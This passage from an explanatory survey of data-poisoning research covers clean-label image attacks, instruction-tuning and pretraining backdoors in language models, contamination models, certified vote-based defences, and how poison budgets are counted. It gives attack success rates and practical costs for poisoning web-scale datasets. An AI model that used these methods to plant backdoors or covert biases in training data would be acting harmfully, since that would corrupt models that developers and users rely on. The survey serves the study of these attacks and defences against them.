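Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay sufficiently aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step of ordinary training also reduces the loss on the attacker's goal. The proof requires this alignment throughout training, but the attacker can arrange it for only one set of parameters. In the run they measured, the average alignment still stayed positive throughout, while on clean data it turned negative.

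With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and $\varepsilon = 16$, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on a ResNet-18, while the feature-collision objective succeeded 1% of the time in the same framework. On a version of ImageNet with over a million training images, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned and $\varepsilon = 8$. This meant altering more than 500 images to change the prediction for one test image. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less about the victim. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its models from users, the wrong label ranked first in only one of five runs, even with a looser pixel limit of $\varepsilon = 32$. It reached the top five in every run.

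### Making the content harder to learn

Unlike a targeted attack, a clean-label backdoor has to make the network learn a trigger. Turner and colleagues found that adding the trigger to images already in the target class hardly works. The network can recognise a bird without the trigger, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. Even when they put the trigger on 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images, the success rate passed 50% for only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

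Their solution was to damage the evidence in the picture. Using a separately trained model, the attacker finds a small change that makes a bird look as little like a bird as possible to that model:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big).$$

The attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the label "bird", which a person still sees as correct. The trigger is now the easiest way for the network to get the label right. Turner and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss on poisoned images during training. The loss was as low as on ordinary images or lower when the trigger was present, but stayed high throughout training when it was removed, which showed that the network was relying on the trigger.

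Adding a little random noise to make images harder to recognise strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. The researchers suggest that when an image has almost no recognisable content, the network can fit the label with only a weak association to the trigger, which the clear content of an ordinary test image then outweighs. Their optimised changes add misleading features instead, so the network has to learn an association with the trigger that is strong enough to override them.

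### What correct labels cost the attacker

On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues reproduced the BadNets attack with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, and found it very effective. The plain clean-label version was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images. With the altered images, 75 were enough for a success rate above 50%, but only on half the classes. Keeping the labels correct therefore made the attack less reliable at the same poison count, and the attacker had to do far more preparation to make it work.

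These results depended heavily on the experimental setting. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common benchmark because researchers had tested attacks with the same goal under inconsistent conditions. On networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and $\varepsilon = 8$, Turner and colleagues' attack and feature collision each succeeded in about 1% of trials. Gradient matching later reached 45% on the benchmark's ResNet-18 but only 8% on the older VGG11. When the attacker prepared the images against several kinds of network at once, success on VGG11 rose to 35%.

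The older attacks may have worked in other settings despite their low scores on the benchmark. Shafahi and colleagues designed feature collision for pretrained networks, and the benchmark imposed its own pixel limit.

Since then, the number of images needed for a backdoor has fallen sharply. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, leave the picture's content alone and choose a trigger that stands out from it. Let $\delta$ now be a fixed pattern added to every poisoned image at strength $\alpha$, and let $\Sigma$ describe how natural images vary. How far the pattern stands out from that variation is

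$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta,$$

which is large when the pattern changes an image in ways that natural images rarely differ. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so a faint pattern that alternates sharply from pixel to pixel stands out. The attacker doesn't need to train a model or see any data to design it, but does need images from the target class to put it on.

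The table compares the result with the best of seven earlier attacks that Yang and colleagues ran with the same pixel limits and poison counts. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, CelebA-8 contains faces in eight classes, and IN-100 contains 100 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Share of target class | Pixel limit | Checkerboard success | Best earlier attack |
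|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 10 | 95.7% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 10 | 96.4% | 11.4% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 10 | 100% | 47.8% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 16 | 83.8% | 57.7% |

An attacker can now achieve with 20 clean-label images what took Turner and colleagues about 75 mislabelled ones. The triggers differ, and a full-control attacker could use the new trigger too, so the comparison doesn't show that correct labels help the attacker. But it does qualify Turner and colleagues' explanation, since a network will learn some triggers even when the picture's content is easy to recognise.

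The attack is less effective on larger images with few examples per class. On IN-100 it needed 520 of the target class's 1,300 images, and with 460 the success rate dropped to 59%. A clean-label attacker who only alters existing images can't poison more images than the target class contains, so a small class may not provide enough. Success also depends on the kind of network. A small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 learned the backdoor only 36% of the time with 20 poisoned images and 54% of the time with 100.

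The experiments also show how the two budgets trade off. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image with a pixel limit of 10 gave 74% success, while twenty images with a limit of 4 gave 37%. Ranking these two attackers by image count alone would therefore put the less successful one first. The pixel limit applies only to training images, so the trigger's strength at test time should be reported as a third quantity. With the same twenty images and a training limit of 4, showing the trigger at a strength of 10 at test time raised success from 37% to 96%.

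### What counts as a correct label in text?

Some text tasks have labels much like those of images. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned language models to judge whether texts were positive or negative, or toxic or harmless. Their attacker wanted the models to treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. The researchers compared a clean-label attacker, who may add only correctly labelled texts, with a dirty-label attacker, who may add anything. Clean-label poison would survive even if the developer relabelled every submitted text.

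To select the poisoned texts, they reasoned from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. Let $c$ be the number of times the name appears in a text and $s$ the text's total score, with higher scores meaning more positive. When the label is "positive", the gradient of the loss with respect to the name's weight is

$$-\frac{c}{1 + e^{s}}.$$

The name's weight therefore rises fastest on texts that repeat the name and that the classifier would otherwise judge negative. A clean-label attacker looks for such texts among the truly positive ones, and finds mostly lukewarm praise. This is Turner and colleagues' idea with borderline reviews in place of images that are hard to recognise. Many of the best candidates had wrong labels in the original datasets, and the researchers had to remove these texts by hand. The correct label for a text this close to the border is partly a matter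 of opinion.

The researchers trained the models on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets and tested them on thirteen other tasks. With 100 poisoned examples, the dirty-label attack made the models misjudge 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, compared with 55.6% for the clean-label attack. The clean-label rate rose to 71.6% with 200 poisoned examples and 77.6% with 400, still below the dirty-label rate with 100.

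With control of the labels, Wan and colleagues also ran a more ambitious second attack. They set the answers to nonsense on a range of tasks, and the poisoned models then failed at many kinds of task whenever the name appeared. Larger models were easier to poison in the first attack, but the largest model was the most resistant to the second.

Fendley and colleagues describe a 2024 attack that poisons the instruction and leaves the response unchanged, which is the closest equivalent to altering an image while keeping its label. But an instruction often has no single correct response. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) studies chatbots that answer open-ended questions, which have "no ground-truth labels". Many answers to "tell me a story" are acceptable, so an attacker who writes the answers can choose among them.

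Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) exploit this freedom in *Phantom Transfer*. They took ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, and had a "teacher" model answer them briefly. The teacher had private instructions to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that another model judged favourable to it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers, but a "student" model fine-tuned on it still came to favour the target.

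Here the attacker leaves the inputs alone and writes labels that look like ordinary, acceptable answers. This would be almost impossible with image labels, because a picture of a dog has only one correct label. Checking each answer for correctness doesn't catch the attack. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on the poisoned data with a random tenth removed, it named the target as its favourite in 33% to 80% of test questions, depending on the target, compared with almost never after clean training. When another model had rewritten every answer, the range was still 8% to 60%. None of the main filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even with a full description of the attack. The researchers suspect that models share associations between the target and subtle habits of wording, but haven't identified the cause.

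However, the attacker must poison much of the training data. Every example in the main experiments was poisoned, and even in the version with a trigger, 25,000 of the 50,000 examples were poisoned. The share of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than the number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack is therefore feasible for someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset, but not for someone who contributes a few examples to a large collection.

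### In pretraining, every token is both input and label

For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, pretraining minimises

$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

so each token is first the answer to be predicted and then part of the input for predicting the tokens after it. Replacing one word in the middle of a document changes a label and many later inputs at the same time. Strictly, an attacker who could change only inputs would be restricted to the first token, which the model never has to predict, and one who could change only labels would be restricted to the last. (Fine-tuning can preserve the distinction if the developer counts only the response in the loss.)

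Anyone whose web page ends up in pretraining data has written both the inputs and the labels, so full control is the normal assumption in pretraining. It is a strong assumption for a carefully labelled image collection. Souly and colleagues let their attacker modify documents in any way, which is a power that anyone who writes a web page already has.

The clean-label idea does carry over in one respect, because the poison need not contain the behaviour it trains into the model. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. Their purpose was defensive, since a dataset's owner could use the secret to check whether someone had trained a model on the dataset. They used gradient matching, with the secret prompt and response in place of the target image and its false label.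 A token can't change by a small amount as a pixel can, so they adjusted the probability of each possible token at each position and then sampled the poisoned text from those probabilities.

They pretrained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. To test for the secret, they counted how often its tokens were among the model's most likely next tokens. For the largest model, the probability of so many matches by chance was about $10^{-55}$. That figure shows how confident the dataset's owner could be, but it is little guide to how often the model would produce the secret. Putting the secret directly into the training data worked better.

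The poisoned text was also mostly gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality filter rejected all of it. Bouaziz and colleagues hid the behaviour with very little poison, but they did not make the text look normal. Draganov and colleagues did both, but in fine-tuning and by poisoning a large share of the data.

Since "clean-label" no longer separates one pretraining attack from another, researchers classify the poison in other ways. For example, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and Loughridge, 2026) distinguishes poisoning by declaration from poisoning by demonstration.

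## Does it matter whether the attacker adds, alters or removes examples?

An attacker who publishes a new web page adds a poisoned example to the training data and leaves the other examples unchanged, while one who edits an existing page replaces a clean example with a poisoned one. Both fully control the inputs and labels of their poisoned examples. The difference between adding and replacing becomes decisive when few clean examples cover the inputs the attacker cares about, because an attacker who can alter or delete those examples can leave the developer with no clean data on those inputs. Across the whole training set, the difference looks trivial.

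### Counting the changes

Suppose the clean training set $D$ has $n$ examples, and the attacker inserts $a$ new ones, alters $m$ and deletes $d$. Poisoned examples are those that the attacker added or altered, so the poisoning rate by examples is

$$\frac{a+m}{n+a-d}.$$

In a training set of 10,000 examples, altering 100 gives a poisoning rate of 1%, while adding 100 gives 100/10,100, or 0.99%. This probably explains why Nelson and colleagues used 101 emails in their attack on SpamBayes, since 101 emails added to 10,000 make up 1% of the enlarged set. The difference grows with the budget. To make up half of the final training set, the attacker must alter 5,000 examples or add 10,000. An attacker who only deletes examples has a poisoning rate of zero, however much damage the deletions do.

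Researchers who prove guarantees often count differently. They use the symmetric difference, the number of examples that appear in one training set but not in the other:

$$|D \,\triangle\, D'| = a + d + 2m.$$

When only insertions and removals are counted, an alteration counts as two changes because it removes the original example and inserts a new one. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) likewise treats modifying points as equivalent to adding and removing them. A budget of 100 therefore allows 50 alterations under this convention, or 100 if each alteration counts as one change.

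### A rare condition among 10,000 records

Suppose a training set of 10,000 medical records includes 50 that describe a rare condition and 5,000 that describe a common one, all with the correct diagnosis. For simplicity, suppose also that the model gives each condition the diagnosis that appears in most of its records. The attacker wants the model to give a wrong diagnosis.

| | Rare condition | Common condition |
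|---|---|---|
| Attacker adds 50 false records | 50 honest, 50 false | 5,000 honest, 50 false |
| Attacker alters 50 chosen records | 0 honest, 50 false | 4,950 honest, 50 false |
| Attacker deletes 50 chosen records | 0 honest, 0 false | 4,950 honest, 0 false |
| Additions needed for a false majority | 51 | 5,001 |
| Alterations needed for a false majority | 26 | 2,501 |

Adding and altering records both give a poisoning rate of about 0.5%. For the common condition, they have almost the same effect, since about 99% of its records stay correct either way. For the rare condition, adding 50 records leaves equal numbers of correct and poisoned ones, and a developer could still find the correct ones by checking against another source. Altering 50 records leaves no correct ones, so no training method can recover the diagnosis from the data. Deletion removes the correct diagnosis without supplying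 a wrong one, so the model can only extrapolate from records of other conditions.

The attacker must be able to choose which records to alter. If the 50 records were picked at random from the whole set, on average only 0.25 of them would concern the rare condition. Almost all the genuine records of that condition would remain, and the attacker's 50 false records would have to outweigh them, just as added records must. Real attackers can often choose from only some of the records. For example, someone who buys expired web addresses can replace images that a dataset links to, but only those at addresses that have lapsed.

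Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give an extreme example of the same problem. Only one value in the data repeats, and it is the average the statistician wants to find. With clean data, the statistician can find it by waiting until a value appears twice. An attacker can erase all information about the average by changing only the few repeated samples to other values.

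### The standard contamination models

Statisticians and learning theorists use several standard models of such attackers. The models differ in what the attacker does, who chooses which honest examples are removed, and how much of the data the attacker sees before acting.

| Model | What the attacker does | Who chooses the honest examples lost | What the attacker sees first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Mixes in new examples | Chance | None of the sample |
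| Subtractive contamination | Removes examples | The attacker | Depends on the version |
| Total-variation contamination | Removes and adds examples | The attacker | None of the sample |
| Malicious noise | Overwrites examples selected at random | Chance | The examples so far |
| Nasty noise, or strong contamination | Replaces chosen examples | The attacker | The whole sample |

In Huber's 1964 model, the data come from a mixture $(1-\epsilon)X + \epsilon N$, where $X$ is the honest distribution and $N$ is any distribution the attacker chooses. The rate $\epsilon$ sets only the average number of poisoned examples, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes, whereas strong contamination caps the actual number.

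In subtractive contamination, the attacker can only delete examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes this as selective censoring. The developer sees only the data that pass the attacker's filter, which must let through at least a share $1/(1+\epsilon)$ of the honest distribution. In total-variation contamination, the attacker can both delete and add, shifting up to a share $\epsilon$ of the distribution's probability from some examples to others.

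Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li developed the theory in 1993. For each example, a biased coin flip determines whether the attacker may overwrite it. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) class this as an additive model, even though the attacker overwrites examples, because the attacker can't choose which ones to remove. The medical attacker whose 50 records were picked at random fits this model. In 2002, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise, which lets the attacker inspect the entire sample before choosing which examples to replace. Strong contamination is essentially the same model for data without labels.

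At a given rate, nasty noise is the strongest of the five, because its attacker can imitate all the others. Malicious noise and total-variation contamination are each at least as strong as Huber's model. An attacker who can only add examples and one who can only remove them can't be ranked this way, because neither can imitate the other.

### Is it the knowledge or the choice of deletions that matters?

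The nasty attacker has two advantages over Huber's: seeing the data and removing chosen examples. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, isolated the first by fixing the permitted changes and comparing an attacker who sees the sample with one who must commit before it is drawn. The developer can cancel the advantage of seeing the data by collecting a much larger sample and training on a random part of it, because the attacker can't know which examples the developer will use. But their proof needs the sample to grow to roughly the fourth power of its original size, so 1,000 examples would become on the order of a trillion. The result therefore shows what is possible in principle more than what a developer with a fixed dataset can do.

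More data does not always make up for examples that an attacker chooses to delete. Added examples can be easier to handle. In *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) studied how to estimate a distribution from samples. They proved that if a learner can do this with clean data, some learner can also do it when an attacker adds examples, with an error proportional to the share added. That learner tries every subset of a suitable size, at least one of which contains only clean examples, and keeps the best estimate. The search is far too slow to use, but it shows that the data still contain the information needed for the estimate after an attacker adds examples.

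For deletions, they found a counterexample. They started with distributions that no learner could identify from any finite sample, and gave each one an extra point whose value reveals which distribution it is. Learning is then easy until the attacker deletes that point. They also proved that if a family of distributions remains learnable after deletions, it remains learnable when the attacker can add examples as well.

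Blanc and colleagues asked the same question about classifiers, considering only algorithms that run in a reasonable time. The answer depends on which input distributions the algorithm must handle. If it has to work for every distribution, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise at the same rate, apart from a modest increase in error. This is because removing examples has the same effect as changing the input distribution, and the algorithm already works for any distribution.

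If the algorithm only has to work for one fixed distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large, under a standard assumption from cryptography. Blanc and colleagues prove this with an artificial task in which the training examples reveal a secret key bit by bit. An attacker who can only add examples can put a false bit beside the true one, but the learner can detect the contradiction and treat that bit as missing. If the attacker replaces the true bit, there is no contradiction to detect. This matters because error-correcting codes can recover from many more bits known to be missing than secretly changed bits. Whether any natural task has such a large gap remains an open question.

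For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, they proved that the gap is at most about a factor of two. An attacker who adds one false example cancels an honest one and needs a second to change the outcome, while replacing an honest example with a false one does both. The ratio in the medical table is also about two, with 51 additions against 26 alterations.

### A guarantee based on a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this kind of accounting to build a defence against attackers who may insert, delete or alter any examples. The developer splits the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote for every prediction. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, assigns each example to a part. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. The rule must depend on the example alone,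 because if it used the example's position in the list, one insertion at the top could move every later example to a different part.

Inserting or deleting an example changes one part, and so can change at most one model's vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. Let $v_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The prediction can't change as long as the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned sets is at most

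$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(v_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 when the rival class $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 models classify an image, with 34 votes for "dog", 12 for "cat" and 4 for other classes, and "cat" wins ties. The formula gives $\lfloor (34-13)/2 \rfloor = 10$. After ten insertions "dog" still leads by at least 24 to 22, but an eleventh could tie the vote at 23, and "cat" would win. Replacing an example can change two votes, because the old example leaves one part and the new one may join another. The prediction is therefore safe against only five replacements.

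Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and on GTSRB (about 39,000 German traffic signs in 43 classes). The table shows how many changes can be made while the vote provably stays correct for half of the test images. The last column gives the equivalent number of replacements, which is half as many.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions | Replacements |
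|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 224 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 254 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 10 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 2 |

With $k$ models, the guarantee covers at most $k/2$ changes, so using more models raises this limit. But each model then has less data to learn from. When Levine and Feizi divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 models, a typical model was right only 23% of the time, and the vote was correct on fewer than half of the images even without an attack.

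The guarantee is much larger when the attacker can change only labels. The developer can then trust the images, let every model learn features from all of them, and divide up only the labels. If the division ignores labels, each flip also affects only one part, rather than possibly two. This version withstood 392 label flips on CIFAR-10, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues' certified classifier and nine insertions or deletions for the general method.

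These guarantees also cover backdoors, as Rosenfeld and colleagues' does, although *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool a model trained on clean data. On CIFAR-10, the number of changes they cover is still small compared with the number attacks make. Yang and colleagues' main backdoor altered 20 images, which counts as 40 changes.

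The vote is also little help with the rare medical condition. If a hash spreads the 10,000 records over 100 models, about 60 of them will receive none of the 50 rare records, so the ensemble may fail to recognise the condition even without an attack. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, found the same problem in networks of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. Splitting a dataset with seven classes into 281 parts left an average of four labelled items in each. With only 80 parts, accuracy had already fallen to about 40%, compared with 79% for one model trained on everything. They reduced the problem by having each model generate extra labels and links from its own part. An attacker on such data can also add, remove or move a link. As with records, adding or removing a link affects one part,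 and moving one affects two.

### Tightening the guarantee

Several later methods improve on the same vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each example to several overlapping models, so that each model trains on more of them. The proof then has to account for which models each example can affect.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. In the example above, the four models that voted for other classes would choose between "dog" and "cat". If all four chose "dog", the margin would grow from 22 to 26. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and a budget of 20 changes, the best version of the method was provably correct on 47.6% of test images, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation. Most of that gain came from training 32 models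 on each part and averaging them. The second round added at most 3.7 percentage points to the averaged models on this dataset.

All these methods assume that a single poisoned example can change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption for label flips. They calculate how many flips it takes to change each model's vote, then find the fewest flips in total that would overturn the majority. On CIFAR-10, their method with ten parts certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median image than the old assumption allowed with 1,000 parts. The exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks, and the method does not cover insertions.

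If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no defence against general attackers can beat Deep Partition Aggregation by more than a constant factor, as long as the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the vote to fine-tuning language models. They divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use among 500 copies of a billion-parameter model. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble produce a different valid call. But running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

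Guarantees for open-ended text were weaker. With preference data divided among 20 models, a plain vote guaranteed only about the first six tokens of an answer against a single change. In practice, the vote also helped against far more poisoning than the proof covers. When Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10% of the preference data, the ensemble cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 49% to 6%.

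### Which operation do published attacks assume?

Nelson and colleagues' spammer added emails, and the face-recognition attack by Chen, Liu and colleagues added photographs. Xiao and colleagues and Jha and colleagues instead flipped the labels of existing examples, and Geiping and colleagues changed the pixels of existing images. Levine and Feizi group earlier attacks similarly, into those that insert examples, change labels or change inputs. They have no group for attacks that only delete examples, although their guarantee covers deletion and theorists have found it very damaging.

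Some attacks can be grouped in more than one way. Levine and Feizi class Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines and Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision as attacks that change inputs. But in both, the attacker altered a copy of an image and added it to the training set, leaving the honest data complete. Biggio and colleagues added an altered digit, and Shafahi and colleagues' one-image attack raised the number of training examples from 1,800 to 1,801.

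The distinction matters little for many backdoors. If the trigger never appears in the clean data, the model has no clean examples of how to respond to it, so altering examples erases nothing relevant. Adding examples should then work about as well as altering them. The distinction matters more when the attacker wants to change how a model handles inputs that clean examples already cover, especially if those examples are few.

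The distinction also matters when reading a guarantee, and papers can be imprecise about it. Rezaei and colleagues define their budget as a symmetric difference but describe it as the number of points the attacker "altered". Under the formal definition, an alteration counts as a removal and an insertion, so their budget of 20 covers only ten alterations. Ghitu and Wicker use the same definition and describe their median result as resistance to an attacker who modifies 0.5% of the data. That result covers 249 changes, which amount to about 125 modified examples, or 0.25% of the data, if each modification counts as two changes.

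## In what units is a poison budget counted?

A figure such as "0.1% of the training data" may refer to the poison budget, which is the most poison the attacker can supply, or to the poison requirement, which is the least the attack needs. Papers often give one number without saying which they mean. The unit also matters, because two attackers with the same number of poisoned documents can have very different amounts of poisoned text.

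### What the attacker has and what the attack needs

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, distinguish how much poison an attack needs from how much an attacker could supply. They pretrained language models on 100 billion tokens and assumed an attacker who could write 0.1% of them. When they lowered the rate for their most effective attack, a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, it still worked at 0.001%. They estimated a real attacker's budget from Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of their data source. Someone could edit about 6.5% of Wikipedia's text just before a snapshot, which gives a budget of up to 0.27%, or 270 times what the gibberish attack needs.

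Some published poisoning rates reflect assumptions about the attacker, so they don't show how much poisoned data an attack needs. According to Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, earlier studies mostly poisoned 5% of the data or less because they assumed an outside attacker who has to avoid notice. A malicious company that fine-tunes a model itself can poison any share of the data.

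Either quantity may stay fixed as a share or as a number when the training set grows. A person with time to write 1,000 web pages can supply a fixed number, while someone who can post on a constant fraction of all websites can supply a fixed share. Suppose an attacker has 1 million tokens of poison, exactly enough for a dataset of 100 billion tokens (0.001%). The table shows how this attacker fares when the dataset grows to 1 trillion tokens.

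| | Requirement stays at 1 million tokens | Requirement stays at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Budget stays at 1 million tokens | Exactly enough | A tenth of what the attack needs |
| Budget stays at 0.001% | Ten times what the attack needs | Exactly enough |

Whether the budget is counted as a rate or a fixed number can change a forecast a great deal. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, found that replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the amounts as 1 million tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, according to a passage quoted in the Kowatek blog's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation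 into LLMs*. This estimate keeps the rate at 0.001%, so it assumes that the number of articles needed grows with the dataset. If that number were fixed, 2,000 articles would still be enough. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues can't show which assumption is correct, because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

### What money and accounts can buy

Money is a natural unit for a real attacker's budget. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets that list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. An attacker who buys expired domains can replace the images on them but not the captions. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

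The same money buys different things in different datasets. With $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of about 100,000 face images, but only about 0.01% of the 2.3 billion images in LAION-2B-en. In numbers of images, the order reverses, with about 610 in FaceScrub and 230,000 in LAION-2B-en. (FaceScrub is also eight years older, and older datasets contain more expired domains.)

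A price can mislead if it covers only part of an attack. Kowatek blog's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI* reports that ChatGPT generated the 2,000 medical articles for $5. That doesn't include the cost of getting the articles into anyone's training data. The price of a domain covers placing poisoned images but not making them.

The number of sources an attacker controls is also a useful unit, because a developer can limit poisoning by account or website more easily than by the attacker's spending. But sources differ greatly in size. Wikipedia, a single source, makes up 4.3% of the data used by Zhang and colleagues and 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer pretraining collection. These percentages use different units and come from different datasets, so "an attacker who can edit Wikipedia" does not correspond to any one poisoning rate.

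Much of what an attacker publishes also never reaches the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for comments posted on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

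$$p = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%.$$

To place $n$ poisoned documents in the training set, the attacker must try $n/p$ pages on average, or about 190,000 pages for 250 documents. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who could skip them would need to post only about 6,300 comments. Another developer's filters would give a different $p$.

Graf and colleagues took the target of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, 3% of the amount in the earlier experiment. This calculation doesn't show whether they would have the same effect.

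### Documents and tokens

The number of documents reflects how many pages the attacker has to place, while the number of tokens reflects how much text the model trains on. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens, for models of several sizes. The models were Chinchilla-optimal, meaning that they trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio once estimated to make the best use of computing power. For the models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the poisoning rates by tokens were

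$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The rate differs by a factor of about 22 although the poison is the same.

Hu and colleagues set their budget as a share of tokens. The lowest rate at which they detected their backdoor was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, spread over 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. They used ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues but only 19% more tokens. As a share of tokens, their budget was about three times the rate Souly and colleagues used for their 13-billion-parameter model and a seventh of the rate for their smallest model.

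Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, which came to only 50,000 tokens. The 250 documents in each study therefore contain different amounts of text.

Tokens are an imperfect unit too, because different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, divide the same text differently. Souly and colleagues built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger, and 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. Ordinary English has about four characters per token, so the longest document should have roughly 1,150 tokens, but the reported average is 1,680. The researchers probably generated the gibberish with one tokenizer and counted it with another that splits it into more tokens. A token count also includes the ordinary text, which may contribute little to the attack.

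A poison budget stated as a share of examples is easy to calculate, but it can mislead when examples differ in length, as it does for the very long attack emails sent to SpamBayes.

### A share of which data?

A percentage also depends on what the researchers divide by. Image papers often report only a share of the training set. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoor success rates of at least 97% on two image datasets, at poisoning rates of 5% and up. On the full MNIST training set, 5% would be 3,000 images. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that a backdoor in an object detector became reliable once the attacker poisoned more than 0.9% of the training samples. A reader needs the size of the training set to convert that percentage into a number of images, since 0.9% is nine images in a set of 1,000 and 9,000 in a set of one million.

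For a backdoor aimed at one class, the share of that class may be more informative. If an attacker alters a share $r$ of a training set with $n$ examples, and all the altered examples belong to a class with $n_c$ examples, the share of the class is

$$r \times \frac{n}{n_c}.$$

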